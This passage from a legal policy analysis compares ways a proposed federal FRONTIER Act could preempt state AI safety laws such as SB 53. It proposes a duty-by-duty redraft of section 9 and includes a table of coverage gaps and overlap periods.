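One-to-one preemption displaces only the state laws that the federal act replaces. In Bullock's example, a federal bill with whistleblower protections and transparency rules could displace SB 53's sections on those two subjects and nothing else. This prevents most coverage gaps and gives companies a uniform rule on each subject Congress regulates.

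Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act and the bill's federal duties cover nearly the same subjects. That helps explain why Bullock, who had called the June draft "net-negative," praised its successor. King quotes him calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." But the dates and the companies covered don't match. Section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties cover only frontier developers.

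That mismatch could grow, because the U.S. House bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have to report incidents to the federal government, and on the sponsors' reading California still could not require a report. King has a different objection to the one-way threshold, that better algorithms may let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. The two problems would reinforce each other, because states could not cover the models that the federal threshold missed.

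#### Hung's conditional preemption

Hung proposes that state laws survive if they meet a federal minimum. The model is section 110 of the Clean Air Act, under which states write plans to meet national air quality standards and can go further. States could also apply for waivers to try different safeguards, as they do in Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. A federal agency could publish technical benchmarks and offer money or simpler procedures to states that adopt them.

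Conditional preemption needs a rule that keeps state laws in force until the federal minimum takes effect. Hung argues that the minimum would protect the public against "federal inertia" because states could act while the federal government delayed, but that is true only once the minimum exists. Before then, states have no standard to meet, as happened when Congress let states copy a federal food label that USDA had not yet written.

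Waivers also depend on the officials who grant them, as California found with its car standards. An administration that opposed state AI laws could refuse waivers or leave applications unanswered.

Hung concedes that the approach would complicate regulation and produce uneven results, but argues that this is acceptable because AI harms are often local. That argument is convincing for facial recognition or hiring software, which are closer to his examples, but less so for frontier models, since stolen model weights threaten people in Boston and Phoenix equally. Conditional preemption suits frontier AI mainly as protection against federal delay.

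#### Leaving the timing to the courts

Congress could also pass a bill with no preemption clause and let courts decide how it affects state laws. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and direct it to help develop voluntary best practices. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favors free enterprise, thinks this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field and so displace state AI laws by implication.

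Voluntary practices seem unlikely to displace state duties, because they do not regulate anyone, and in *Myrick* the Supreme Court refused to treat the absence of a federal brake standard as a form of regulation. If they could displace state duties, this would be the worst design for continuity, because nobody would know when those duties had ended until a court decided, and no federal duty would have replaced them.

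### Redrafting section 9

The FRONTIER Act already lists its federal duties and gives most of them a start date or a deadline for setting one up, so a duty-by-duty clause would need few new parts. In plain words, section 9 could provide that:

1. A state duty on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting ends for a developer 120 days after that developer must comply with the matching federal duty. The act lists the matching pairs.
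2. A federal duty counts only once developers have somewhere to file any report it requires and state attorneys general can enforce it. An attorney general can opt in by letter, without waiting for regulations.
3. During the 120 days, a copy of the federal report or audit satisfies the state duty.
4. If a federal duty expires, or if an agency or court ends or suspends it, the state duty applies again immediately. The same happens if the federal reporting channel closes for more than a week.
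5. States can still penalise earlier violations, and developers must report every incident they discovered before the state duty ended.
6. A developer with no matching federal duty keeps its state duties.

The 120 days would give officials time to check that federal reports were arriving, and would cover the first federal quarterly summary. Companies would also have a firm end date, because the period would run automatically from the start of each federal duty. The redraft leaves out the word "new" because the clause would apply to both existing and future state laws.

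With the same signing date, and assuming that federal officials meet their deadlines, the redraft would change the gaps as follows.

| Duty | Federal duty starts | Gap under the bill | State duty ends under the redraft | Gap under the redraft | Overlap under the redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | March 1, 2027 | None | June 29, 2027 | None | 120 days |
| 24-hour alert | March 1, 2027 | None | June 29, 2027 | None | 120 days |
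| Critical safety incident report | August 28, 2027 | 180 days | December 26, 2027 | None | 120 days |
| Quarterly summary of internal risks | August 28, 2027 | 180 days | December 26, 2027 | None | 120 days |
| Published safety framework | March 1, 2028 | 366 days | June 29, 2028 | None | 120 days |
| Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | March 1, 2028 | 366 days | June 29, 2028 | None | 120 days |
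| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois) | March 1, 2028 | 60 days | June 29, 2028 | None | 120 days |
| Framework of a company below the federal spending threshold | Never | Permanent vacuum | Never | None | None |

If the reporting channel opened two years late, on August 28, 2029, the redraft would still leave no gap in incident reporting, and the overlap would still last 120 days. The state duty would end on December 26, 2029, so companies would have to report to the state for 731 more days.

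Most of the overlapping requirements would be cheap to meet. A developer could publish a single framework and a single transparency report for all the governments, and email the states copies of its federal incident reports. The audit would be the largest expense, because the Illinois audit requirement would start on January 1, 2028, as planned. The bill's compliance audit has nearly the same terms, so one audit should normally satisfy both laws.

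A company that wants a single national rule would get it on each subject about four months after the federal duty began. King's argument for uniformity does not depend on ending the state duties sooner. The sponsors would give up only the months in which companies had neither federal nor state duties, and the permanent exemption for companies the federal law does not cover.

Under the redraft, the Justice Department could still block a state's case by suing first and settling for little. Congress would also need to let states continue their cases when a settlement falls well short of the penalty they sought.

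The other weakness is that the rules could become outdated after the handover. The bill lets the Under Secretary ask for more information in each incident report but not add a new kind of incident, and states could no longer add one either. Congress could adopt Bullock's two-year limit and count it from the day each state duty ends. State law on incident reports would then resume on December 26, 2029, alongside the federal duty, unless Congress voted to renew the preemption. Sponsors who want a permanent national standard would probably resist the limit, and they could drop it without reopening any of the gaps in the table.
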